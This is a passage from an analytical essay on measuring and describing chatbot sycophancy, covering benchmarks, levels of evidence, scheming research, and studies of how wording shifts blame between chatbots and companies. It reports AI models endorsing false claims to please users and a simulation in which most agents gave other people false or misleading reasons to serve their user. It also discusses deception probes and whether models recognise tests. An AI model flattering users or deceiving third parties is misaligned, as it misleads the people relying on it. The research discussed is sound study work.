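The same team's other measure tests whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal, and states that sellers offer a late discount in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. Given a late discount, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a deal at 67%. The model's error is the difference between this figure and the probability it states, and the researchers check whether the error grows when the user gives an opinion. The calculation gives the user's opinion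 no weight, so this measure doesn't allow for any evidence the opinion provides.

Agreeing with the user can reduce the error by accident. If the model gives 60% after the discount, and 65% when the user says he expects a deal, its estimate has moved closer to the right figure. If it had started at 75%, a move in the same direction would have taken it further away. In the results, users' opinions generally increased the error where a model's estimate had already moved too far, and reduced it where the estimate had not moved far enough. A low error is therefore not evidence that users' opinions don't affect a model's estimates.

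Atwell and colleagues call a model's stated probabilities "beliefs" but define these as "behavioral commitments" and make no assumption about internal states. If the stated probability rises from 70% to 95% after the user adds only an opinion, they count the change as sycophantic, whatever caused it. They also write of "sycophancy motives", but their measurements would be the same without the phrase.

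### Human answers as the standard

Probabilities are less useful in case B, because "moving" and "original" are matters of degree and taste. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' replies with people's instead. Its test, ELEPHANT, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of *face*, the self-image that someone wants to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect a person's face by affirming them, or by not correcting them or imposing on them. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much.

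Researchers gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and had GPT-4o label both the models' replies and human answers. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

| Behaviour | Models (average) | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedging, or suggesting instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
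| Recommending only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

For example, a user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o's answer gave strategies for doing so, whereas the human answer described fear as a good ally. A fifth measure used forum posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers described the poster as not in the wrong in 42% of these cases.

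The difference between the models' rate and the human rate is similar to the excess, but its baseline is people's behaviour instead of the warranted probability. Measuring it doesn't require assuming a motive, since a reply can protect someone's self-image whether or not anything in the model represents that self-image.

People's answers are not necessarily good, and Cheng, Yu and colleagues do not treat them as correct. Comparing a model with people also depends on which people a researcher chooses. Yang and colleagues rescored the human answers and found reassurance in 19.3% of answers to advice requests but 6.7% of those on the forum about blame. A model that reassured users in 15% of its replies would do so less often than the people answering advice requests but more than twice as often as those on the forum.

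A person summarising the test can also reintroduce motives. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, describes a later version of ELEPHANT with four measures: validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement. It says that a focus on affirming the user may lead a model to give undue praise "to maintain favor". None of the four measures can detect whether a model is trying to maintain favour.

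### Three conditions and a judgement

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* uses annotators' judgement as its standard and sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the reply loses accuracy or independent judgement as a result. The reply may become less factual, leave a doubtful premise unexamined, express too much certainty, or omit a correction or a relevant alternative, so it need not contain a false statement.

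In case B, the cue is the author's pride, and the praise shifts to match it. The reply is a worse guide to the story because it omits weaknesses that a reply to someone else would have included. If the model had written that sharing a story takes courage and then described the flat characters, the reply would have been warm but not sycophantic. Checking for omitted weaknesses distinguishes these two replies, whereas counting reassuring phrases could give both the same score.

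The framework also describes how a reply shifts. The reply may endorse a claim outright, build on a false premise, give misleading praise or comfort, or reverse a position without a good reason. A separate scale rates the harm as low, medium or high. The evidence that annotators can apply the framework consistently is preliminary and comes from a pilot with 48 examples.

These definitions leave out motive, but most still require someone to judge how much agreement is too much. With Bayes' rule, someone must decide how much weight a user's opinion deserves. ELEPHANT requires a choice of people to compare the model with, and the framework requires annotators to decide when a reply has become materially worse. The shift involves no such judgement, so it cannot show that agreement is excessive. A large shift would have been proper if the woman had quoted the ferry company's Sunday timetable.

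Researchers can handle disagreement about the norm more easily than disagreement about a motive. Two researchers may differ over whether forum readers judge people too harshly in cases like C, but each can publish how often the model sided with the user and name the standard used, so that readers can apply a different one. Readers can't make a comparable adjustment to a claim about a hidden motive.

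### What each test measures

A single percentage for "sycophancy" may also hide what the researchers did. Batzner and colleagues found five main approaches:

- The user's message includes a personal description, such as being a doctoral student at MIT, and researchers check whether the answers fit that description.
- The user challenges an answer with a question such as "Are you sure?"
- The question contains misleading keywords.
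- The user makes a misleading statement about an image.
- Another language model grades the replies or supplies a comparison.

A claim about an agreeable model is more informative if it describes the test used, because different tests have different weaknesses. A model that adjusts its answer to a user's personal description may be responding sensibly, since a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same medical result. A model that changes its answer after a challenge or a misleading keyword may have generally unstable answers, which is a different fault from agreeing with users. If another model grades the answers, it has its own biases. Readers can see which of these problems to consider when a paper reports that "the model changed 40% of its correct answers when asked 'Are you sure?'", but not when it reports that "the model was 40% sycophantic".

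Batzner and colleagues' main criticism is that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Only one study used human evaluators, who rated the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers measure human perception before claiming sycophancy, and otherwise use terms such as "response alignment".

Whether readers' impressions matter depends on the claim. A reply that endorses a false statement about the Great Wall is wrong even if every reader finds its tone neutral. But those impressions are relevant to a claim that a chatbot fawns on its users, and researchers can now measure them with Rehani and colleagues' scale.

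### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, including deception, scheming and sycophancy. They distinguish three levels of evidence by what each allows a researcher to claim:

- **L1, behavioural:** what the model does. In a given setting, and by a given method of scoring, the behaviour occurs at a certain rate.
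- **L2, functional:** what the behaviour causes downstream. It reliably has a certain effect in realistic conditions, and if the effect is on people, the researchers have normally tested it with people.
- **L3, causal-mechanistic:** why the behaviour happens. A training signal, an instruction or something inside the model produces it, and the researchers have intervened on this cause and tested other explanations.

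Their central rule is that readers should treat a claim about intent as unsupported unless it has L3 evidence. Without that evidence, the author should limit the claim to what the results show.

A study does not have to establish every level, or establish them in order. A researcher can establish a narrow cause without showing any harm to users. The evidence needed also depends on the decision. A measured rate of agreeable behaviour may be enough to justify monitoring, while evidence of harm strengthens the case for restricting a product. Gupta and colleagues reserve L3 for cases such as a safety argument that must still hold when conditions change.

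Even for an L1 claim, anyone who reports how often a chatbot praises weak stories should name the grader and the threshold, because these choices can change the measured rate. In a study of whether narrow training makes models misbehave more widely, Gupta and colleagues scored the same replies with different grading models and thresholds, and the rate of bad behaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Another of their experiments shows how easily a measurement can be misnamed. They tested two published deception *probes*, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activity. The test text was harmless, such as sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game, and translations of someone else's lie, but the probes often classified it as deceptive. The probes may have been responding to falsehood or to topics associated with deception. A probe for "approval-seeking" could fail in the same way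 by responding to an author's pride or a warm tone.

A claim about intent requires L3 evidence, but L3 evidence is not always enough. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering experiments provide causal evidence about agreement but do not show whether the model had a goal. A test for a goal would have to vary what earns approval. Gupta and colleagues include this kind of test in L3 when they mention behaviour that fits a stable objective under different incentives. People with different theories of desire could still disagree about whether passing such a test is enough to support a claim about intent.

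AI companies' descriptions also differ in level. Anthropic's figure of 9% for excessive validation or praise in personal guidance is an L1 claim. OpenAI's statement that the updated GPT-4o "aimed to please the user" reads as a claim about intent, but the company's evidence supported only the claim that the update made replies more agreeable.

### Human terms and the apes that seemed to talk

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for models were common and becoming more so. They describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that affects even technical experts.

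Counting the human terms applied to models cannot show that those terms misled anyone. Researchers say that a program "reads" a file, for example, and no one draws false conclusions from it. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the terms, such as the assumption that tests designed for people suit models, or that a model must reason in ordinary language. They accept that the terms are often useful but argue that the assumptions limit what researchers try. The idea that agreement and praise belong to a single character trait may be another such assumption.

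*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Admirers took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. But she may have been signing separately for the water and the bird, and researchers could not tell which from a single anecdote.

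The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Nim could have learned that making many signs eventually brought food, without learning any grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues think some research on scheming repeats these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing results in terms that assume the conclusion. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues object that recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from knowing that one is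 taking a test. They compare the researchers' conclusion to saying that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can sort photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

Researchers can make the same error when they interpret agreeable behaviour. A model may classify a message as coming from someone who wants praise without that classification affecting its reply. Like Nim's trainers, researchers can also prompt the behaviour they hope to observe, for example by describing an approval-seeking character in the system prompt.

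The comparison with apes has limits. Research on agreeable behaviour already uses control conditions and many trials, and the evidence that chatbots agree too much doesn't depend on anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly, so a claim that is unfounded now may become true. They ask researchers to check what each mental term implies, not to stop using such terms. "Deception", for example, implies that the deceiver has an accurate view of the facts and misleads someone else. Similarly, the claim that "the model knew better" needs at least a test showing that the model answers correctly when no one suggests a wrong answer.

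### When a goal helps to predict behaviour

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) deliberately keep human terms. They argue that an observer who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than one who doesn't. They say this attribution makes no claim about mental states.

In one simulation, four employees of an invented company leave personal AI agents to divide up the team's work in a group chat. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in private that they want to avoid Bob because he has harassed people. One of the two women must work with him. Their agents can read these private messages and have instructions not to reveal them. Of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 135 pursued the task that would keep their user from working with Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons.

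A variation of the experiment supports describing the agent's behaviour in terms of goals. A colleague asked Alice's agent for a meeting at 4 pm, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent presented the colleague's meeting as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. In a control condition where Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually offered to move the colleague's meeting. The description "it is trying to keep Alice away from Bob" fits both results, while "it declines meetings that clash with earlier ones" does not fit the control condition.

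However, the goal predicted the outcome that agents favoured better than it predicted the means they used. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol made no misleading statement, although the model readily used the excuse about 4 pm. Every agent based on Kimi K3 misled the others in the main experiment, but Kimi K3 rarely used that excuse. The instructions about confidentiality were stricter in the variation, which may explain part of the difference. Taraz and colleagues assert that naming a goal improves predictions, but they do not measure this. They could test it by showing two groups of people the first half of each run, telling only one group the supposed goal, and comparing their predictions of the second half.

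The researchers had planted the goal in Alice's messages, so "The agent acts on Alice's wish to avoid Bob" predicts the same behaviour without giving the agent a wish of its own. Taraz and colleagues also define "deception" without requiring intent, as systematically trying to cause a false belief. Their judge uses observable criteria, such as whether a claim contradicts something the agent has already read.

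Gupta and colleagues also see some value in human terms as shorthand. Such terms can suggest what researchers should look for, and very technical language can hide an urgent risk from policymakers. Some properties, such as being directed at a goal, may arise in both people and machines, so calling them "anthropomorphic" could prejudge whether machines have them. Gupta and colleagues would keep human terms if each study defines them concretely. They also accept that people must sometimes act before the evidence is strong, as long as they don't call that evidence settled.

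Mentioning a model's goal is useful mainly for long tasks, where an agent can reach the same result in many ways and its past actions are a poor guide to its next one. For a single reply to a proud author, a plain description of the model's behaviour is just as useful for predicting what it will do.

### Five sentences rewritten

The table shows five common kinds of sentence, reworded for each level. The results in them are invented, and a researcher could write each version only after doing the corresponding experiment. None of the L3 versions mentions a wish, a fear or a hope, because an experiment can identify a cause of agreeable behaviour without showing that the model has a goal. To keep "to win approval" in the first row, a researcher would also have to vary what earns the author's approval.

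| Original sentence | L1: what the model did | L2: what this caused | L3: why it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model flattered the user to win approval." | It called a weak story "moving" in 70 of 100 trials when the author said she was proud, and in 15 when she made no comment. | Authors who read the praise corrected fewer faults in their next draft than authors who read a neutral review. | Halving the weight of user ratings in training reduced the praise from 70 trials to 30, while reviews without the author's remark stayed the same. |
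| "The model caved in under pressure." | It changed 40 of 100 correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 12 after a neutral remark. | Users who saw the answer change were more likely to give the wrong answer in a later quiz. | Disabling a small set of attention heads prevented 25 of the 40 changes, and disabling others at random prevented 2. |
| "The model knew the claim was false but wanted to agree." | It rejected the claim in 95 of 100 neutral trials and endorsed it in 60 of 100 when the user asserted it. | Readers of the endorsement became more confident in the false claim. | Removing one internal direction cut the endorsements from 60 to 20, and the model still accepted well-supported corrections. |
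| "The model took his side so that he would come back." | It said he had done nothing wrong in 50 of 100 replies, although most of the people who read his account blamed him. | People who read such replies were less willing to apologise and more inclined to use the model again. | Removing data on return visits from the reward signal lowered the figure from 50 to 35. |
| "The model is afraid to contradict people." | It left a false premise uncorrected in 55 of 100 replies. | Readers repeated the false premise more often than people who had read a correction. | Adding polite corrections to the example dialogues lowered the figure from 55 to 20, while adding the same number of unrelated dialogues had no effect. |

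## How wording affects the public and who is held responsible

Premise 6 is mainly about newspaper readers, who usually see the word "sycophancy" without the definition a researcher can provide. Germani and Spitale argue that if people talk about "sycophantic models" for long enough, they will start to regard models as social actors with character traits, and that this could "misdirect both blame and intervention". People would blame the chatbot instead of the company, and try to teach it not to flatter when they should be questioning the rewards that made flattery common.

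Companies should answer for what their chatbots write, since a chatbot can't pay compensation or redesign its own training. Whether the word "sycophantic" leads people to think otherwise is an empirical question.

### The developers' attitude and the model's behaviour

Germani and Spitale would keep the word "sycophantic" for people. A developer or an executive can be sycophantic towards users, regulators or politicians, while a model can only be more or less complacent. They combine the two descriptions in three cases:

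| Developers | Model | How this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Not sycophantic | Complacent | A well-meaning team trains the model on short-term user satisfaction, and agreeing with users is an easy way to earn it. |
| Sycophantic | Complacent | A company exploits agreeable replies to keep users comfortable and coming back. |
| Not sycophantic | Not complacent | Developers reward correction and penalise uncritical agreement. |

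This distinction is useful because companies with very different aims can produce the same reply. The man in case C would read the same thing, that he was right to put his own needs first, whether the company wanted to keep him chatting or had never considered the matter. Only the company's records and staff could show which was true.

The table omits sycophantic developers whose model is not complacent. For example, a firm that sold a chess tutor might be desperate to please customers who wanted harsh criticism. More seriously, "not sycophantic" covers both a team that had no reason to expect agreeable behaviour and a team that saw signs of it and released the model anyway. Most people would judge the second team more severely. This makes it hard to place OpenAI's release of the agreeable GPT-4o update, which came after some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

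Georgetown Law lists questions for companies that would help separate these cases. They include what a company knew about the risk before it released a model, whether it compared how agreeable and less agreeable versions affected user retention, and whether its executives' pay depends on user growth or on how many messages people send. An investigator could answer all these questions without knowing whether the chatbot wants anything, even though Georgetown Law defines sycophancy as the pursuit of approval.

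Germani and Spitale's claim about misdirected repair is weaker than their claim about blame. Training a model not to flatter is not an alternative to examining its rewards, because developers normally do it by changing the model's example dialogues or the rewards themselves. The word "sycophancy" has not stopped specialists from looking at the rewards either, since most of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey blamed RLHF or similar training. A company could add "do not flatter" to its system prompt and leave the rewards alone, but it could do the same if everyone called the problem complacency.

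### Advice from Brookings and the Electronic Privacy Information Center

Two American policy organisations extend the argument to all human-like language for AI. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) is about laws and contracts. A law that refers to a decision that "AI makes" blurs the difference between a system that produces an output and an institution that chooses to act on it. Brookings recommends that laws describe systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that lawmakers name those involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule could say which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed the program, and what threshold it applies.

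Brookings also avoids human verbs because they make requirements vague. An agency that orders a system able to "see an apple" has not specified the light, the distance or how many mistakes are acceptable. "The chatbot must not be sycophantic" would be a poor contract term for the same reason. A buyer could instead specify the largest acceptable increase in false endorsements when a user states an opinion.

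Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning organisation, wrote *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* for the general public. They object to headlines such as "Turns Out, AI Makes Stuff Up to Try to Make Us Happy", arguing that such language makes chatbots seem responsible for their output and helps companies distance themselves from harm. They advise describing what a product does, for example by saying "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "The chatbot changed its mind".

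The suggested sentence avoids attributing a mental state, but it also loses information. If a chatbot withdraws a correct answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", "inconsistent outputs" omits which answer came first and what the user wrote in between. "The chatbot gave the right answer, then a wrong one after the user questioned it" also avoids attributing a mental state and is much more informative. Neither sentence mentions the company. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves call chatbots' outputs "sycophantic" and still make clear that the developers are responsible, so the word does not prevent a writer from holding a company to account.

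Brookings and the Electronic Privacy Information Center give plausible reasons to think wording affects who is blamed, but neither cites an experiment in which changing the wording shifted blame. The research Brookings cites on voices, names and personalities is about how companies design chatbots, not how other people describe them. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 studies of human-like chatbots and found little empirical work connecting observed effects to advice on governance.

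### Experiments on credit and blame

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. The Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, which was apparently generated with lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist. Obvious received all the money. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case to study how descriptions of an AI affect the credit people give to the humans involved.

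In the main experiment, which had roughly 320 participants judging from the published statistics, some people read about an artist who used an AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the AI artist assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm. They also gave the technologist a larger share of the prize money or, if the picture had broken copyright law, of the fine.

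For a chatbot, the technologist's role is closest to the developer's, so this result goes against premise 6. Describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility towards its maker and away from the person using it. However, the text about the AI artist also described actions that the tool did not take. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the language or the described behaviour caused the difference.

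*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) further supports premise 6. In the first study, 180 people read about real-life incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility between four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. They also rated how much the AI had a mind, from 1 to 7. Each extra point was associated with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The programmer's share did not fall significantly.

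In that study, Joo measured only impressions that people already had, so the results don't show that the impression of a mind caused the company's share to fall. In a later experiment with 163 participants, Joo tried to create the impression. Some read that "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee and *Star Wars* and has a dog, had decided which hospital staff would get a vaccine first. Others read about an unnamed program. Joo concludes from the experiments that people are more likely to blame an AI if they perceive a mind in it. But these personal details suggest a mind far more strongly than one adjective in a news report does.

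Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI did rather than how they described it. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

| Who chose what | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
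|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

These ratings depended heavily on who chose the hacking and hardly at all on who chose the goal. This suggests that wording might matter when it implies who chose the means. "The chatbot flattered her to win approval" implies that the chatbot chose flattery as a means. "The chatbot gave the kind of reply that the company had rewarded" implies that people at the company had a large part in the choice. If readers take these sentences literally, they may blame the chatbot more after reading the first. But Carro and Lagnado did not test such sentences, and readers may well take "flattered" as a figure of speech.

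In another of their experiments, the story also mentioned the developer. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause and rated the user as less of one, but their rating of the AI did not fall. Mentioning the developer may therefore reduce blame on the user more than on the AI.

### Experiments that changed only the wording

The largest experiments that kept the facts the same and changed the language found little effect. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues recruited 954 people and invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two self-driving vehicles. Each participant saw both products in a pair, one described in human-like language and the other in plain language, assigned at random. They then chose the product they would trust more for their own use or expected to give better output.

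Across both studies, people chose the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of decisions about their own use and 50.9% of decisions about output. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. For their own use, people preferred human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants. In the first study they preferred plain descriptions of drones, but this did not recur in the second. With so many comparisons, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. The method may also have hidden a small effect, because many participants chose by what the product did; one said they would trust AI with goods sooner than with people.

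In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommender systems, in either a human-like or a neutral version. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, safety testing and loss of control.

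Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these four sets of articles. The researchers used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking and was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

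The remaining 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. But the researchers found evidence that even these articles left the rankings of developers and users largely unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that any text of this length could have altered them. Ranking three parties is also a crude measure, since someone might blame a company much less than before and still rank it first.

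Some of the neutral texts named companies. The human-like text called recommender systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the neutral one described algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". Even so, the evidence for these systems favoured no effect on the developer's ranking. A change of grammar may therefore not change public opinion quickly, though Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that one session does not.

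### A warning that mentions no motive

Plain descriptions might help users to resist agreeable behaviour even if they do not change who gets the blame. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a description on 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw one of these:

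- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The second text with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective. The largest difference, in trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, was 0.18 standard deviations. Yet people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw none. For the banner that warned only about agreement, the estimated improvement in willingness to repair was 0.06 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.17, so a small benefit is possible.

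"It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" is close to an ideal description of agreeable behaviour because it attributes no motive and uses no specialist vocabulary. If people who see that sentence throughout a conversation are still about as sure of themselves as they would be without it, replacing "sycophantic" with "complacent" in news reports is unlikely to protect them.

### The missing comparison

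None of these experiments compares "sycophantic" with "complacent" or a neutral phrase, and no other published experiment seems to. The evidence on premise 6 therefore comes from studies of other words, and most of it suggests the immediate effect would be small.

A fairly simple direct test could have participants read a short news report about case C that describes the chatbot as "sycophantic", as "complacent", or as taking "users' side more than the facts warrant". Half the reports in each group would state that the behaviour "emerged during training", and half that the company "rewarded replies that users liked". All six versions would include the same background paragraph on how raters' choices affect training, so that readers had the same facts.

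Participants would then rate on separate scales how much the chatbot, the company and the man were to blame, so that blaming one more would not require blaming another less. They would also choose a remedy, such as retraining, regulation or lessons for users. To find out whether readers inferred a motive, the researchers could ask whether the chatbot would behave differently if the man could not see its reply. A seventh report, in which executives ignore a clear warning from testers, would show whether the blame scales respond to anything. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per condition to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, so seven reports would need about 4,900 people. A second survey some weeks later, after participants had read several such reports, would test whether the effect builds up slowly.

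If premise 6 is correct, people would blame the chatbot more and the company less when the behaviour is called "sycophantic" than when it is called "complacent". If saying that the behaviour "emerged" rather than that "the company rewarded" it affected blame more than the adjective did, writers should pay more attention to whether they mention the company than to which label they use.

### Structural wording can also leave people out

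There is good reason to expect that result, because "The behaviour emerged from training" attributes no motive to the model but also leaves out the people who trained it. Germani and Spitale's definition of complacency leaves people out too, calling it a *structural* tendency that exists because "training data, reward signals and design favour agreement". They mention developers in separate sentences and in their table, but they could have written the same sentences about sycophancy.

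Later in the article, they warn that treating agreeable output as a technical quirk obscures how companies profit from it. When a company measures success by how long people stay and how friendly they find the chatbot, disagreement can hurt its results, and agreeable behaviour may be a predictable result. This is a good argument, but it also counts against their own vocabulary, because a spokesman could say "our model showed some complacency" and make the behaviour seem like a natural process for which no one is responsible.

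Ruling out blame for the model also doesn't guarantee that the company will take on the model's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, calls this problem "blame leakage". Three of its participants, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, assigned 40% of the fault to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. If jurors could no longer blame the AI, its 15% would have to go elsewhere. The company's share would rise to 55% if it took all of that, and any smaller rise would mean that some blame had leaked to the user or the victim.

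Something similar could happen with "complacency". After arguing that models have no agency, Germani and Spitale say that "responsible users" should learn about confirmation bias and avoid phrasing questions in ways that invite agreement. This is sensible advice, but a reader could conclude that the woman in case B received false praise because she worded her message badly. Their own article therefore gives reason to doubt their claim that the new word places agency in developers.

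Writers can avoid both problems by making the developer the subject of the sentence, since a company can accurately be described as an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that an active verb such as "says" presents its subject as an agent, although the review does not treat this as a proven cause of anthropomorphism.

| Sentence | Who or what acts | What a reader could ask next |
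|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot flatters people to win their approval." | The chatbot | Why does it want approval? |
| "The chatbot is complacent." | The chatbot, barely | Why doesn't it check? |
| "The agreeable behaviour emerged from training." | Nobody | What happened in training? |
| "The company rewarded replies that users liked." | The company | Who approved this, and what did they know? |

Only the last sentence leads directly to someone who could answer the question. It also leaves the company's intentions open, since a team can reward replies that users like because it hopes those are the helpful ones.

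A claim about a company needs evidence, just as a claim about a motive does. OpenAI has said that it added a reward signal based on users' ratings, so a writer can report that as fact. For many other chatbots, nobody outside the company knows what the company rewarded. Some open models agreed too readily even before any training on preferences, so "the developers rewarded agreement" might be false of them. "The developers released the model without testing for this" might be true instead, but that needs checking too. The company that trained a model is also not always responsible for a reply. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot took people's side because the researchers had instructed it to.

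### Laws that do not depend on the model's intent

Lawmakers need descriptions that a court can apply, and a court cannot question a chatbot to establish its motives. California's SB 1119 avoids this problem by defining "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on users. A judge then has to decide how the replies are likely to affect people, for which experiments provide evidence, but does not have to decide whether the chatbot wants anything. The bill keeps the word "sycophantic", which Germani and Spitale reject. However, a legal definition replaces a word's everyday meaning, so calling the same behaviour "excessively complacent" would not change how the law worked.

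The European Union's AI Act also refers to effects. It bans certain manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies if this distortion is "the objective, or the effect" of the techniques, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended it. Purpose is still partly relevant, because the Act describes some of the banned techniques as "purposefully manipulative". The ban probably would not cover the chatbots in cases A to C, where the harm is modest and the replies may reflect only a tendency to agree.

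Another approach is to treat a chatbot as a product. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe their organisation's model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which would make developers liable for the harm that unsafe chatbots cause. A manufacturer can be liable for a ladder that collapses without anyone attributing a motive to the ladder, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. People's intentions may still matter. A court might punish a company more heavily if its managers knew that agreeable replies were harming users and kept the behaviour because it raised revenue. Evidence would come from emails, test results and pay schemes, the kinds of record that Georgetown Law asks about.

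Rules that only require companies to inform users are less promising. Brookings notes that emerging laws in California and New York require disclosures when people talk to a simulated persona, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, telling participants that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. A rule limiting how often a chatbot endorses users' mistakes would address the behaviour itself, and regulators could test for compliance.

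### Describing the three cases to a general reader

A journalist who wanted to report cases A to C could use these sentences:

- **Case A:** "The chatbot correctly told one user that the Great Wall of China cannot be seen from the Moon, but told another that it can, after he said he was fairly sure of it."
- **Case B:** "The chatbot called a weak story moving and original when its author said she was proud of it, but listed the story's faults when someone sent the same text without comment."
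- **Case C:** "The chatbot told a man that he had been right to put his own needs first, although he had given away a place on a trip that he had promised to a friend."

None of the sentences names a motive or uses a label such as "sycophantic" or "complacent". They also leave out the company, because the three cases do not show what it did. A journalist who found out could add, for example, that the company had trained the chatbot on users' ratings, but should not imply that the ratings caused these particular replies unless someone had tested that.

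The sentence about case A leaves out how often the chatbot makes this mistake. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question by chance, so two conversations do not show that the man's remark changed the answer. The sentence about case B also leaves out how often the mistake happens, as well as who judged the story to be weak. A reader who distrusts critics might want to know whether that was one editor or a panel. The sentence about case C mentions the broken promise but not the friend's account of it, which the chatbot never received, and leaves readers to decide how wrong the man was.
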